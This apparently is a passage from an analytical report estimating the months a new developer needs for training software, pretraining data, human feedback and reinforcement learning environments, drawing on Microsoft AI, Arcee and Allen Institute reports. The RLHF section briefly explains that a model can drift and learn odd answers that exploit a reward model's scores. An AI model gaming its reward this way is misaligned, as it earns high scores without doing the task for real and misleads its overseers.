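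To catch subtler errors, Microsoft AI requires that two pretraining runs with the same settings, software and hardware layout produce exactly the same model. This slows training, but any unexplained difference points to a bug or a faulty part.

Training can go wrong even when every machine works. In January 2026, the American start-up Arcee AI released Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model. In early attempts to train it, the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts became unstable. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, suspected the usual method of balancing the experts, which adjusts each expert by a fixed amount and so keeps overshooting. They switched to adjustments that shrink as the imbalance shrinks, and the final run was stable.

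### How failures turn into days

Goodput is the share of running time in which a cluster makes useful progress, so

calendar time = time without interruptions ÷ goodput

Microsoft AI's pretraining run took 510 hours, or 21 days. Of those hours, 459 were productive, which gives a goodput of 90%. The 51 lost hours included 18 hours of slow running, 14 hours when training had stopped, and 6.5 hours of repeating work done since the last checkpoint. At 60% goodput, the run would have taken 765 hours, or 32 days. The hypothetical company's run needs 46 days of productive time, so it would take 51 days at 90% goodput and 77 days at 60%.

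A goodput of 60% is realistic for a team doing this for the first time. Meta AI expected training OPT-175B to take about 33 days on roughly 1,000 chips if nothing failed. The training took about two months, a goodput of around 55%. Meta's engineers restarted the job by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. By 2024 Meta had automated most of this work. During 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, but training still made useful progress more than 90% of the time.

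A simple formula shows how a team can reach 90% despite so many failures. If failures arrive at random, each one destroys on average half the work between two checkpoints, and the team then has to restart the job:

share of time lost ≈ (half the time between checkpoints + restart time) ÷ time between failures

Suppose two teams have clusters that fail every three hours, and only their software differs. The first team saves every hour and needs 42 minutes to restart, so on average it loses 72 minutes out of every 180, and its goodput is 60%. The second saves every 10 minutes and restarts in 13, so it loses only 18 minutes, and its goodput is 90%.

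Larger clusters need faster recovery because they fail more often. If the company's 44,000 chips failed at the same rate as Meta's, the cluster would fail about every 70 minutes. Losing 18 minutes each time would reduce goodput to about 74%.

Poor goodput therefore adds weeks to a run. A team loses more time if it has to abandon a run and start again, and the published goodput of a successful run leaves out any earlier attempts. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Trinity Large finished without a spike in its training error. But Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told the newsletter Interconnects that during the first ten days, training would start well and then collapse after about a trillion tokens.

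### Why reinforcement learning needs a second system

Pretraining software reads text that already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model has to generate its own attempts before it can learn from them. A developer needs a second system to manage this. Some chips run the model to generate attempts while others use the scored attempts to update it. Microsoft AI's largest job used 4,096 chips for generating attempts and 768 for updating the model.

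Tasks that involve tools also need sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the model can edit files and run commands. Microsoft AI creates a new sandbox for each task and destroys it afterwards, so nothing carries over to the next one. The sandboxes also have to be reliable. A task that works on one cluster can fail on another that has a shorter time limit or less memory, and the model then gets a low score for a correct answer.

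Attempts vary greatly in length, and the longest can reach 128,000 tokens. If every chip waited for those to finish, most would sit idle. Microsoft AI therefore generates attempts and updates the model at the same time, which leaves some attempts coming from older versions of the model. Learning from very old attempts can destabilize training, so the system discards any that are more than eight versions behind.

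A harder problem is that the generating software and the training software give slightly different probabilities for the same token, and over a long attempt the differences add up. Early in Microsoft AI's project, this sometimes made training collapse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the damage had started long before anyone could see it. Instead, the team took a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, trained it on good attempts from the failed run, and continued from there. Collapses became rarer as the team made the two systems agree more closely.

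Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee, told Interconnects about a similar problem in which the two systems can choose different experts for the same token. A newcomer may lose weeks to this because a numerical mismatch can look like a bad training method.

### What is free and what is left to build

Free software exists for every one of these jobs, but both companies still had to do a lot of work.

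| Job | Free software | Work that remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting and training the model | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, TorchTitan | Microsoft AI wrote its own framework; Arcee modified TorchTitan heavily |
| Saving and restoring progress | PyTorch's checkpoint library | Microsoft AI rewrote most of it and made saving over ten times as fast |
| Generating attempts | vLLM, SGLang | Microsoft AI used SGLang but had to make its results agree with the training software |
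| Coordinating reinforcement learning | TRL, OpenRLHF, verl | Microsoft AI wrote its own system to work across several thousand chips |
| Scheduling jobs and handling faults | Kubernetes, Ray | Microsoft AI added its own hardware tests, monitoring and repair process |

Microsoft AI wrote its own training framework because it wanted full control, so its example doesn't show that every developer needs to write one. Arcee is an example of how far a small company can get with free software and outside help.

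### How much Arcee could buy

Arcee had 30 people and just under $50 million in total capital, according to VentureBeat. It had mostly adapted other companies' models for customers, and the first model it pretrained itself, released in July 2025, had only 4.5 billion parameters. Trinity Large came out six months later, with thirteen people working on it full time. The Decoder puts the cost at about $20 million, and Arcee says this sum paid for four models.

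Arcee outsourced two large parts of the pipeline to other companies. Prime Intellect managed the chips, and DatologyAI prepared the training data. Prime Intellect supplied expertise as well as machines, since seven of the technical report's named authors, including the first two, work there.

The team spent about two months choosing a design and then worked out how to implement it. Before the main run, it tested the software on two smaller models, training one for about 45 days and the other for just over 30, on 512 chips. Training Trinity Large then took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips.

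The B300 was so new that free software did not fully support it. Sirovatka and colleagues describe searching through daily test versions of PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks, because early versions did not support some B300 features and later ones ran more slowly. The chips also failed intermittently, though new firmware reduced the problem.

The speed Arcee gave up can be roughly estimated. Training Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, at six per active parameter per token. If a B300 has the same 16-bit speed as a GB200, Arcee got about 9% of its chips' peak speed over the 33 days, compared with about 17% for Microsoft AI, including interruptions. Part of the difference may come from Arcee's design, which uses only 13 billion parameters per token and so gives each chip less to calculate between exchanges of data.

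Arcee made less progress on reinforcement learning. It released Trinity Large as a "preview" with another month of training planned. Atkins told Interconnects that Arcee's reinforcement learning system still needed a lot of work, and that the model could not yet make a hundred tool calls before answering. Arcee later released a version for reasoning and agent work.

The case shows that a small company can borrow or buy most of what it needs for pretraining within six months. It is weaker evidence about a frontier model, because a run of 10²⁶ operations is about 75 times as large as Arcee's and would probably expose faults that never appear on 2,048 chips.

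### How much coding agents help

Arcee did this work in 2025. By May 2026, AI coding agents could rewrite a large program in days.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a different programming language. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. About 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked on it at a time, and the new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. At public prices, the AI would have cost about $165,000. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic and used one of its unreleased models, so he has an interest in the result, but the code is public and in use.

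The speed depended on careful preparation. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate the code's common patterns, and Claude wrote the rules down as a guide. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Two separate copies of Claude reviewed every line for bugs.

The agents also started from software that already worked. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and could run on both the old and new versions. When Sumner's agents were unsure what a function should do, they could read the original. Even so, 19 known bugs got through, mostly where the same line of code meant different things in the two languages. The essay *What's in a codebase?* argues that a product's code is the most faithful description of what the product does. A rival that has never seen the leader's training software lacks that description.

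The rival's agents can still read Megatron-LM and TorchTitan as references. They can also train a small model on one chip, train it again across many, and check that the results agree. Microsoft AI uses a related test, comparing each new version of its software with stored results from standard models. Agents should therefore help a lot with parallelism, checkpoints and speed, where a small test can show whether the code works.

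Agents help much less with faults that appear only in large runs. Arcee's early attempts collapsed after about a trillion tokens. At the average speed of the final run, reaching that point takes about two days, so ten days would allow only about five attempts. An agent might suggest a better fix, but the team would still have to wait about two days to see whether it worked.

Suppose that without agents, building the software would take five months of writing code and testing it on a few chips, and four months of large runs that reveal faults. If agents make the first part five times as fast, it takes one month, and the whole project takes five months instead of nine, which is less than twice as fast.

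### How many months to allow

A reasonable estimate is three to six months for a team that uses 2026 coding agents and whose senior engineers have already trained a large model on thousands of chips. Three months covers pretraining and a basic reinforcement learning system. The upper figure adds three months to make reinforcement learning stable on thousands of chips, which Arcee had not finished after six months.

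Pretraining software alone can take less time to build. Meta AI's OPT-175B project lasted 78 days, and the training run took about two months of that, which leaves less than three weeks for preparation. But Meta AI did not start from scratch, its model was not a mixture of experts, and it did no reinforcement learning.

An inexperienced team should allow 8 to 14 months. This includes an extra three months for learning on small models and two to five months for restarting a large run that fails. Both additions are judgements, and few teams have published timings to check them against.

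The hypothetical company starts out inexperienced, but it may hire people who have built training software before. If it hires several in its first three months, it should finish the software three to six months later, or six to nine months after starting. Not all of this time delays the project, because the data team can start its small experiments as soon as the software works on a few hundred chips.

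Several signs suggest that a team is behind schedule:

- It has set a date for the final run but has not yet trained a smaller model for several weeks without serious trouble.
- Its goodput in rehearsals is below about 80%, or nobody can say what it is.
- Engineers still notice stalled jobs by chance and restart them by hand. Arcee's system raises an alarm if three minutes pass without a completed training step.
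- Two identical runs give different results and nobody can explain why.
- Reinforcement learning works on a few hundred chips but collapses on a few thousand.

Outsiders can rarely check any of these, but they can see what a developer releases. If a developer publishes a good base model and then takes many months to add a reasoning version, its reinforcement learning system is probably late.

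## Estimating the time to assemble pretraining data

A data team can start collecting text on the first day, before the training software is ready, but it will need a lot of text. Microsoft AI pretrained its model on 30 trillion tokens of text. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) gives a total of 45 trillion tokens for Inkling, including text, images, audio and video. These totals are not directly comparable, because a token of audio carries different information from a token of text, and each type of data needs its own tools.

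Computers can do most of the processing in days or weeks. Negotiating for text that isn't free takes longer, as does running experiments to find out which text is worth using.

### Collecting and cleaning the text

Microsoft AI collected web pages, PDFs, code, books, and journals. Its own crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, supplied about 1.2 trillion pages. Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, supplied roughly 300 billion more. The speed of collection depends mainly on machines, but a crawler must limit its speed to avoid overloading the sites it visits.

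How quickly a rival can get books and journals depends mainly on contracts. Microsoft AI got its books and journals from several suppliers, partly through direct agreements with publishers, and built a separate process for each supplier's files. They run to March 2026, while its web pages stop at September 2025 and its code at June 2025. The books and journals may have the latest cutoff because the contracts took longest, but Microsoft AI doesn't explain the difference.

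The next job is to extract the useful text from each page and drop the menus and advertisements. For ordinary pages, the time this takes depends mainly on computing speed and the choice of program. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web text, cites a finding that one free extraction program is about eight times as fast as another, with similar results. Pages with equations or code take engineers more time. Microsoft AI found that its usual program often damaged both, so it built a second process for scientific pages.

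Then the team removes junk and duplicates. The best public record of this comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models with all their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many of 252.6 billion Common Crawl pages remained after each step. The table scales these figures to 1,000 pages.

| Step | Pages left |
| --- | --- |
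| Pages collected | 1,000 |
| Remove spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages, and pages not in English | 154 |
| Remove exact copies | 51 |
| Remove near-copies | 39 |
| Remove passages repeated across pages | 38, with 14% less text |
| Select pages for the final mixture by topic and quality | 12 |

Most of this loss comes from steps that require little judgement. *FLUX* (2026) counts tokens instead of pages and reports that a language check removed 81% of the tokens in a sample from a 2025 crawl. A standard set of rules on features such as word counts and symbols removed only 1.4%. Once the software exists, these steps need only machine time.

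Judging quality is harder because someone has to decide what "good" means. Microsoft AI trained a program to score English pages on traits such as accuracy and educational value, then discarded the bottom 70%. About 4 in 1,000 pages from its own crawl ended up as general English text, though it processed science, code and other languages separately. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They discarded the worst pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times, after experiments showed this worked better than a simple cut-off.

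Reading samples by hand is slow but catches faults that automatic filters miss. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil model whose developers dropped one dataset after noticing that placeholders had replaced its numbers and English words. Building the corpus took more of the project's time than training the model.

### Removing test questions

Copies of public tests are all over the web, often with the answers. If they stay in the training data, the team can't trust its experiments. Microsoft AI noticed that adding data meant to improve coding also improved scores on tests of obscure general knowledge, because the data contained leaked test questions. It now removes whole websites that host machine-learning datasets and searches everything else for close matches to test questions, but it calls these methods imperfect.

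The search is automated. Writing new tests that cannot have leaked takes longer. Microsoft AI has nearly 40 such tests, some commissioned from outside experts. A newcomer should order these tests early because the mixture experiments depend on them.

### Choosing the mixture

The mixture is the share of training that each source gets. More than half of Microsoft AI's mixture was code, even though its web pages supplied more distinct text. Experiments determine how long this stage takes, because nobody can tell by reading the data which proportions will produce the best model.

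Small experiments to choose a data mixture are quick. Ettinger and colleagues trained a batch of models with only 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with different proportions of each category of data, to predict the best mixture. They trained about five models per category, or 120 for 24 topics. By the usual formula, each model took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take one H100 an hour and a half even at 10% utilisation. A newcomer with a few hundred chips could train the whole batch in an afternoon.

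The data mixture that works best for small models may not work best for large ones. For an earlier generation of its model, Microsoft AI compared a mixture rich in science with one that was about half code. On small models, the science mixture did better on science. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. Halfway through, the code mixture overtook the science mixture on science too. Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two good but repetitive science sources, from which the larger models soon had nothing more to learn.

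At the speed of Microsoft AI's final run, each of those large models would have taken more than eight days on 8,192 chips. Together, the two used nearly 90% as much computation as the final pretraining run. Microsoft AI later found a way to avoid most of this computation by checking each promising mixture at several sizes and limiting how often any dataset could repeat. A newcomer can copy the published method, but should still allow time for one misleading result that only a large run reveals.

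Work on the data mixture can start before all the data is ready, so one late source need not delay the whole project. Ettinger and colleagues began with another group's web corpus while they were still cleaning their own. Their PDFs arrived much later than the other sources, so they froze the proportions they had already found and tested only how much PDF data to add.

### Adding specialised data late in training

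In mid-training, the short stage after pretraining, Microsoft AI raised science and mathematics to 35% of the mixture, kept code at 55% and added no new material. Ettinger and colleagues looked for new material and used other models to generate some of it. They considered 25 sources of mathematics, ran 80 short trials and kept five of the sources. In a typical trial, they continued training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens from the new source and 5 billion of web text, then compared the result with that of training on web text alone.

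If they used their 7-billion-parameter model, one trial would take less than six hours on 64 chips at their reported speed, and all 80 would take about 19 days. They also ran five rounds of longer tests on complete mixtures. Experiments and judgement determine how long the work takes, but it rarely delays a project because the team can do much of it during the main run.

### What a newcomer can download today

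A newcomer can skip most of the cleaning by downloading an existing dataset. Dolma 3, the web text the Allen Institute used to train Olmo 3, is 36.5 terabytes, which would take about eight hours to download at 10 gigabits per second.

| Open collection | Size | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | 9.3 trillion tokens, of which 5.9 trillion form the final mixture | Mostly English web pages to December 2024, with academic PDFs, code and mathematics |
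| Nemotron-CC, the best-known part of NVIDIA's Nemotron collection | 6.3 trillion tokens | English web pages, including 1.9 trillion tokens written by models |
| HPLT | 30 trillion tokens | Web text in almost 200 languages |

NVIDIA's *Nemotron Datasets* describes a wider collection, which the company releases under permissive licences along with the training recipes. NVIDIA also gives the figures for Nemotron-CC. Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) describe HPLT as probably the largest publicly available multilingual collection. These collections overlap heavily because they all draw on crawls of the same web, so adding up their sizes would overstate how much data a newcomer could get.

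Other developers already build on these collections. NVIDIA's supplied about 70% of the text for *Motif 3* (2026), a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists every dataset in a corpus of about 27 trillion tokens, so a newcomer could use it to find sources for a corpus close to the size of Microsoft AI's.

Downloaded data still needs checking. *SwaFlow* (2026) reused the Dolma 3 mixture and found passages marked for removal, with no instructions for removing them. It left them in, which probably had little effect because they made up less than 2% of the web text, but each such problem takes time to notice and resolve.

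### What it cannot download

The largest gap may be in code. Dolma 3 has 137 billion tokens of distinct code and Microsoft AI had 7.4 trillion. Only 1.3 trillion of Microsoft AI's tokens came from ordinary files. Most of the rest recorded how programmers changed their code and discussed the changes, which is useful for training a model to do the same work. The original projects are public, so a newcomer could rebuild this collection, but it would have to copy and process a vast number of them. It could not get other companies' private code.

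Open data also falls short on books. One open collection of scanned library books has about 200 billion tokens, a third of what Microsoft AI had in books and journals. Newer books and most commercial archives require an agreement or a purchase.

Developers also keep most of their experimental results private. Microsoft AI published the share of each broad category in its data mixture, which spares a newcomer some searching. It did not publish the weight given to each of the hundreds of individual datasets, or the results from the several thousand small models used to choose those weights.

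### Blocked crawlers and copyright

Websites are making it harder to collect new text. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, announced in mid-2026 that from 15 September it would block AI training crawlers by default on pages with advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). In August it began writing its customers' choices into robots.txt, the file where a site lists what crawlers may take (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). By late September, 17% of sites on Cloudflare blocked AI training, while fewer than 1% blocked search engines (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*).

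That difference favours companies that own a search engine. Sites want to appear in search results, so they let those companies' crawlers in. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft under which a site can stay in search results and refuse AI training. But Rijo reports that Microsoft plans to honour the rule in Bing only from early 2027. A start-up whose crawler only gathers training data has no search traffic to offer sites and faces the block now.

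Blocking therefore burdens latecomers more than leaders, who copied many of these pages before the blocks began. Latecomers can still get some of them from Common Crawl, whose old copies anyone can use. But Common Crawl is incomplete, and *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out that filtering can't recover a page that Common Crawl never fetched.

Blocking reduces the freshness and variety of web text more than its volume. Microsoft AI had 8.1 trillion distinct tokens of general web text and trained on only 4.5 trillion, so a newcomer that lost 17% of its web text could still fill its mixture. However, the blocked sites may include some of the best writing, such as recent journalism. Blocking should therefore add little time to the forecast but somewhat increase the risk of a weaker model.

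In June 2025, a US judge ruled in the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use and that Anthropic could buy and scan printed books, but that it had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The settlement is less than a fifth of what the company spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

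A latecomer can avoid paying a settlement like the leader's if it buys the books before training on them, but this takes time. Buying and scanning books is faster than negotiating with every publisher because it doesn't require anyone's consent. It is still legally risky, since other courts may disagree with one trial judge's ruling.

### What better data is worth in computing power

A rival can use extra chips to make up for some weakness in its data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* measures how much extra computation this takes, using small models that combine public training recipes and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

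Better data reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of about 1.5 a year. A rival that uses last year's open corpora might therefore need 50% more computation. The hypothetical company with 50,000 chips would need 69 days of productive training time instead of 46. Because the difference is only 23 days, a company with plenty of chips would lose time by spending a year improving the data before starting.

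This calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, ten million times fewer than a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and tested the models on easy questions. Large models may gain less from strict filtering because they can also learn from mediocre text. Leaders may also have private data that is much better than anything public, in which case the rival is more than a year behind on data.

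Ettinger and colleagues at the Allen Institute report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size after training on one sixth as many tokens. Because the models are the same size, this took about one sixth of the computation. Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what the paper's methods achieved, because the training data included other models' outputs.

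The detailed scores support that caution. The Olmo model beat Qwen 3 on a 2025 mathematics competition, 78.1% to 70.9%, but lost on a test of graduate-level science, 57.5% to 67.3%. Before post-training, the Olmo base model also trailed Qwen 2.5, an older Alibaba model, in mathematics, code and science. Good data probably reduced the training needed several-fold for some skills and much less for broad knowledge.

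### Two ranges in months

Dates in technical reports give a rough check on any estimate. A team usually stops collecting web text well before it releases a model, and the time between those two dates covers the last round of data work and all the training.

| Model | Newest web text | Published | Gap | Main source of web text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motif 3 | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 months | NVIDIA's open collection |
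| JoyAI-LLM Flash | October 2025 | April 2026 | 6 months | Common Crawl, cleaned by the developer |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | September 2025 | June 2026 | 9 months | Microsoft's own crawl and Common Crawl |
| Olmo 3 | December 2024 | November 2025 | 11 months | Common Crawl, cleaned by the developer |

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a follower that cleaned its own 20.7 trillion tokens, so a six-month gap is possible without a ready-made corpus. For Olmo 3, training and evaluating the first large reasoning model took 56 days, which leaves about nine months for everything else. These gaps exclude the time the teams had already spent building their tools.

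The next table estimates how long the data work alone would take two newcomers. The figures are judgements based on the cases above, and they assume a capable team and a few hundred chips with working software.

| Stage | Starting from open corpora | Using only licensed data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtain the text | Up to 1 month | 6 to 12 months |
| Extract, clean and remove test questions | 1 month | 2 to 4 months |
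| Choose the mixture and test it | 2 to 4 months | 2 to 4 months |
| Prepare data for late in training | During the other stages and the main run | During the other stages and the main run |
| Total | 3 to 6 months | 10 to 20 months |

The hypothetical company may use open datasets, so the first column applies to it. It should plan for six months, because its staff have never chosen a data mixture before. AI agents may shorten that time. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, notes that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error. The agents would still have to wait for the larger test runs.

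The second column depends on what "licensed" means. *Agaram 2.5B* accepted any dataset that its publisher had released under an open licence, regardless of how the publisher got the text. A rival that follows the same rule can use much of the open material and finish in three to six months. The longer range applies to a rival that needs permission from whoever owns the text itself.

A rival that uses only strictly licensed data may never get enough. Microsoft AI had 600 billion tokens of books and journals, only 2% of its distinct text. Even if a rival trained on that amount eight times, the most Microsoft AI allowed, it would have 4.8 trillion tokens, less than a sixth of the 30 trillion. Licensed code and news archives would add to this, and other suppliers may have more to sell. But a forecaster should still allow a substantial chance that the rival finishes its corpus on time and falls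 short of the frontier.

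## Estimating the time to build human feedback and reinforcement learning

A rival can download most of its pretraining text, but it has to buy or make much of what it needs for post-training. Human feedback takes a few months to buy. Practice tasks that reward the right behaviour take longer, because many of their faults appear only when the rival trains its own model on them.

### How human feedback trains a model

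OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers people had written, then fitted a reward model to people's rankings of GPT-3's own answers, and finally used the reward model's scores to train GPT-3 further.

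To fit the reward model, the developer takes pairs of answers and adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the request, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and log is the natural logarithm. σ is the curve that CAISI uses to turn a difference in ability into a chance of success, and in this formula it turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If both answers score the same, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

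The developer then trains the main model to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))

over many requests x and the model's own answers y. π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y to request x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that it would have done so before this stage began. The second term penalizes drift from the starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. If an answer has become 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6, so a β of 0.1 takes 0.46 points off its score.

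The penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on answers like the starting model's. If the main model's answers become too different from those, the reward model's scores become unreliable, and the main model may learn to produce odd answers that score too highly. OpenAI also mixed ordinary pretraining text into this stage, because RLHF alone made the model worse on some public tests.

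### The labour behind a million comparisons

Suppose a developer wants one million comparisons and each takes five minutes, for a total of about 83,000 hours. A vendor that supplies 500 people for 30 hours a week could finish in under six weeks. At an assumed $50 an hour, the work would cost about $4.2 million.

A million human comparisons is a realistic number. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 requests. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each request yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million overall. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap, so they give the reward model less information than the same number of separate ones. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early chat model, gives a figure of 1,418,091 comparisons, which arrived in 14 weekly batches. At five minutes each, they would have kept about 280 people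 busy for the whole period.

Developers rarely publish such counts now, so contracts are a better guide to current practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a typical small contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers data weekly for six weeks. At the rates assumed above, that buys 120,000 comparisons. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's accompanying course adds that buyers throw away much of the first few batches while they work out what they want.

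The six-week figure also leaves out the work of finding good raters. OpenAI gave its contractors a screening test, trained those who passed, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Meta found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models, so a buyer should try several vendors before placing a large order.

OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair has one better answer and raters make independent mistakes, each rater picks the better answer about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right 93% of the time, but collecting three votes per pair would triple the work to 250,000 hours, or 17 weeks for the same 500 people. Some disagreement is a real difference in taste, which extra votes can't remove. A sensible buyer would pay for three votes only on a sample, to find unclear instructions and careless raters.

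Many comparisons do little to improve the reward model. Meta asked raters how much better the preferred answer was. Its helpfulness reward model predicted their choice 81% of the time when they rated one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they rated the difference negligible, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Repeating the work adds the most time. As the main model improves, it gives answers unlike those the raters judged, so the reward model becomes less accurate. Meta therefore collected new comparisons on its latest model before each round of training, and went through five versions. The Manning edition of Lambert's book lists this need for fresh comparisons as one of the two main difficulties with preference data, along with the cost and complexity of collecting it.

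If the developer splits the million comparisons into four rounds, each round needs about a week and a half of rating. With another two weeks per round to retrain and test both models, the four rounds take about three months. Choosing vendors, writing guidelines and running a pilot add two months, bringing the total to five. A newcomer can do this preparation before it has a base model, but it can't collect comparisons on its own model's answers until that model exists.

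### AI judges as a substitute

Developers can ask another model to compare or score answers. *VickreyFeedback* (2024) used an open dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four answers to each of 63,967 requests. A person who spent five minutes on each answer would need about 21,000 hours to score them all.

Microsoft AI uses AI judges mainly for speed. When it wants to change its model's behaviour, it can rewrite the judge's instructions without waiting for new comparisons and a new reward model. The judges tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Microsoft AI balances them with simple rules on length and with its reward model, trained only on human comparisons.

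In one check, the reward model gave at least 3 points out of 5 to 88% of the answers that broke Microsoft AI's safety policy. Microsoft AI now has a separate safety judge, and any answer that fails its test gets the lowest possible reward.

AI judges shorten the later rounds more than the first. A newcomer can cut the number of human comparisons, perhaps by a large factor, but still needs enough to check whether the judges agree with people.

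### Practising on tasks with automatic checks

For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the reward model with a known answer or a set of tests. Microsoft AI has the model make a group of attempts at each task and gives each attempt a reward R. The attempt's advantage is

A = (R − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

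Tasks have to match the model's current ability. Microsoft AI first has the model attempt each task 16 times, and keeps the task only if between 5% and 80% of the attempts succeed. It then runs 128 attempts at each task it keeps. As the model improves, more tasks become too easy to teach it anything, so the developer needs a steady supply of harder ones.

This kind of training has grown quickly since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. One reason is that a program can score millions of attempts by the same standard. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports using about 100 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as the company used for its previous coding model, on the same pretrained base. The preview version scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's reasoning team grew from a dozen people to more than 300, former member Ashvin Nair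 said in a 2025 interview on the podcast Latent Space.

Not every developer had moved as far by January 2026, when SemiAnalysis estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much computing power on post-training as on pretraining. Human feedback remains important for behaviour that no program can check. When Microsoft AI combined its three specialist models, a third of the training examples covered helpfulness and safety, although those examples made up only 2% of the text because their answers were short.

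### How many tasks a developer needs

Published counts range from tens of thousands to millions, depending mostly on how much work each task takes to make.

| Developer | Kind of task | Number | Where they came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, for V3.2 | Coding | 24,667 | GitHub |
| Microsoft AI | Fixing code in real projects | 265,617 | GitHub, through an automated process |
| Microsoft AI | Competitive programming | 160,000 | Selected sources and vendors |
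| Microsoft AI | Questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and science | More than 5 million | Textbooks, papers, forums, competitions and vendors |
| Microsoft AI | Using business and consumer software | 130,000, in more than 150 environments | Written by models |
| OpenAI, for ChatGPT Agent | Copies of websites, each of which can support many tasks | Hundreds | Vendors |

Thinking Machines Lab reports the number of attempts at tasks instead of the number of tasks. Its model Inkling made more than 30 million attempts over two long training runs. If the lab, like Microsoft AI, had its model make 128 attempts each time it used a task, it used tasks about 234,000 times. If it used each task five times, it had about 47,000 tasks.

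The attempts themselves take substantial time. SemiAnalysis reports that developers such as Moonshot AI can run more than 10,000 environments at once. If 10,000 attempts run at a time and each lasts half an hour, 30 million attempts take about two months. Mathematics problems take less time, and long coding tasks take more.

Automation can supply large numbers of coding tasks. Microsoft AI began with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub. It kept the 4.87 million that programmers had accepted, that included tests and that addressed a recorded problem. An AI agent then tried to install each project so that its tests would run, and succeeded for 2.08 million of the changes. Further checks left 265,617 tasks, about one for every 380 original changes. SemiAnalysis describes an open project that used a similar method to turn 450,000 changes into 21,336 tasks.

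### What environments cost and who sells them

More than 35 companies sell environments, according to SemiAnalysis. Most have fewer than 20 employees and serve no more than three customers. Older data companies such as Surge, Mercor and Turing sell them too. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes a shift around 2024 from cheap crowd labour to software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who design tasks in teams. Mercor profits from that shift, but other accounts of the market agree with its description.

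Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers, and most of the public price figures come from their article.

- A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A few complex programming tasks cost $20,000.
- A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product such as Slack about $300,000.
- A contract is often worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a quarter.
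- Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as a product the vendor can also sell to others.

At $200 to $2,000 each, Microsoft AI's 265,617 coding tasks would have cost between $53 million and $531 million, which explains why it automated the work. Anthropic has reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. A rival with less money can choose $200 tasks, but a bad one wastes far more than its price, because training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, according to an estimate cited by Barber and Denain.

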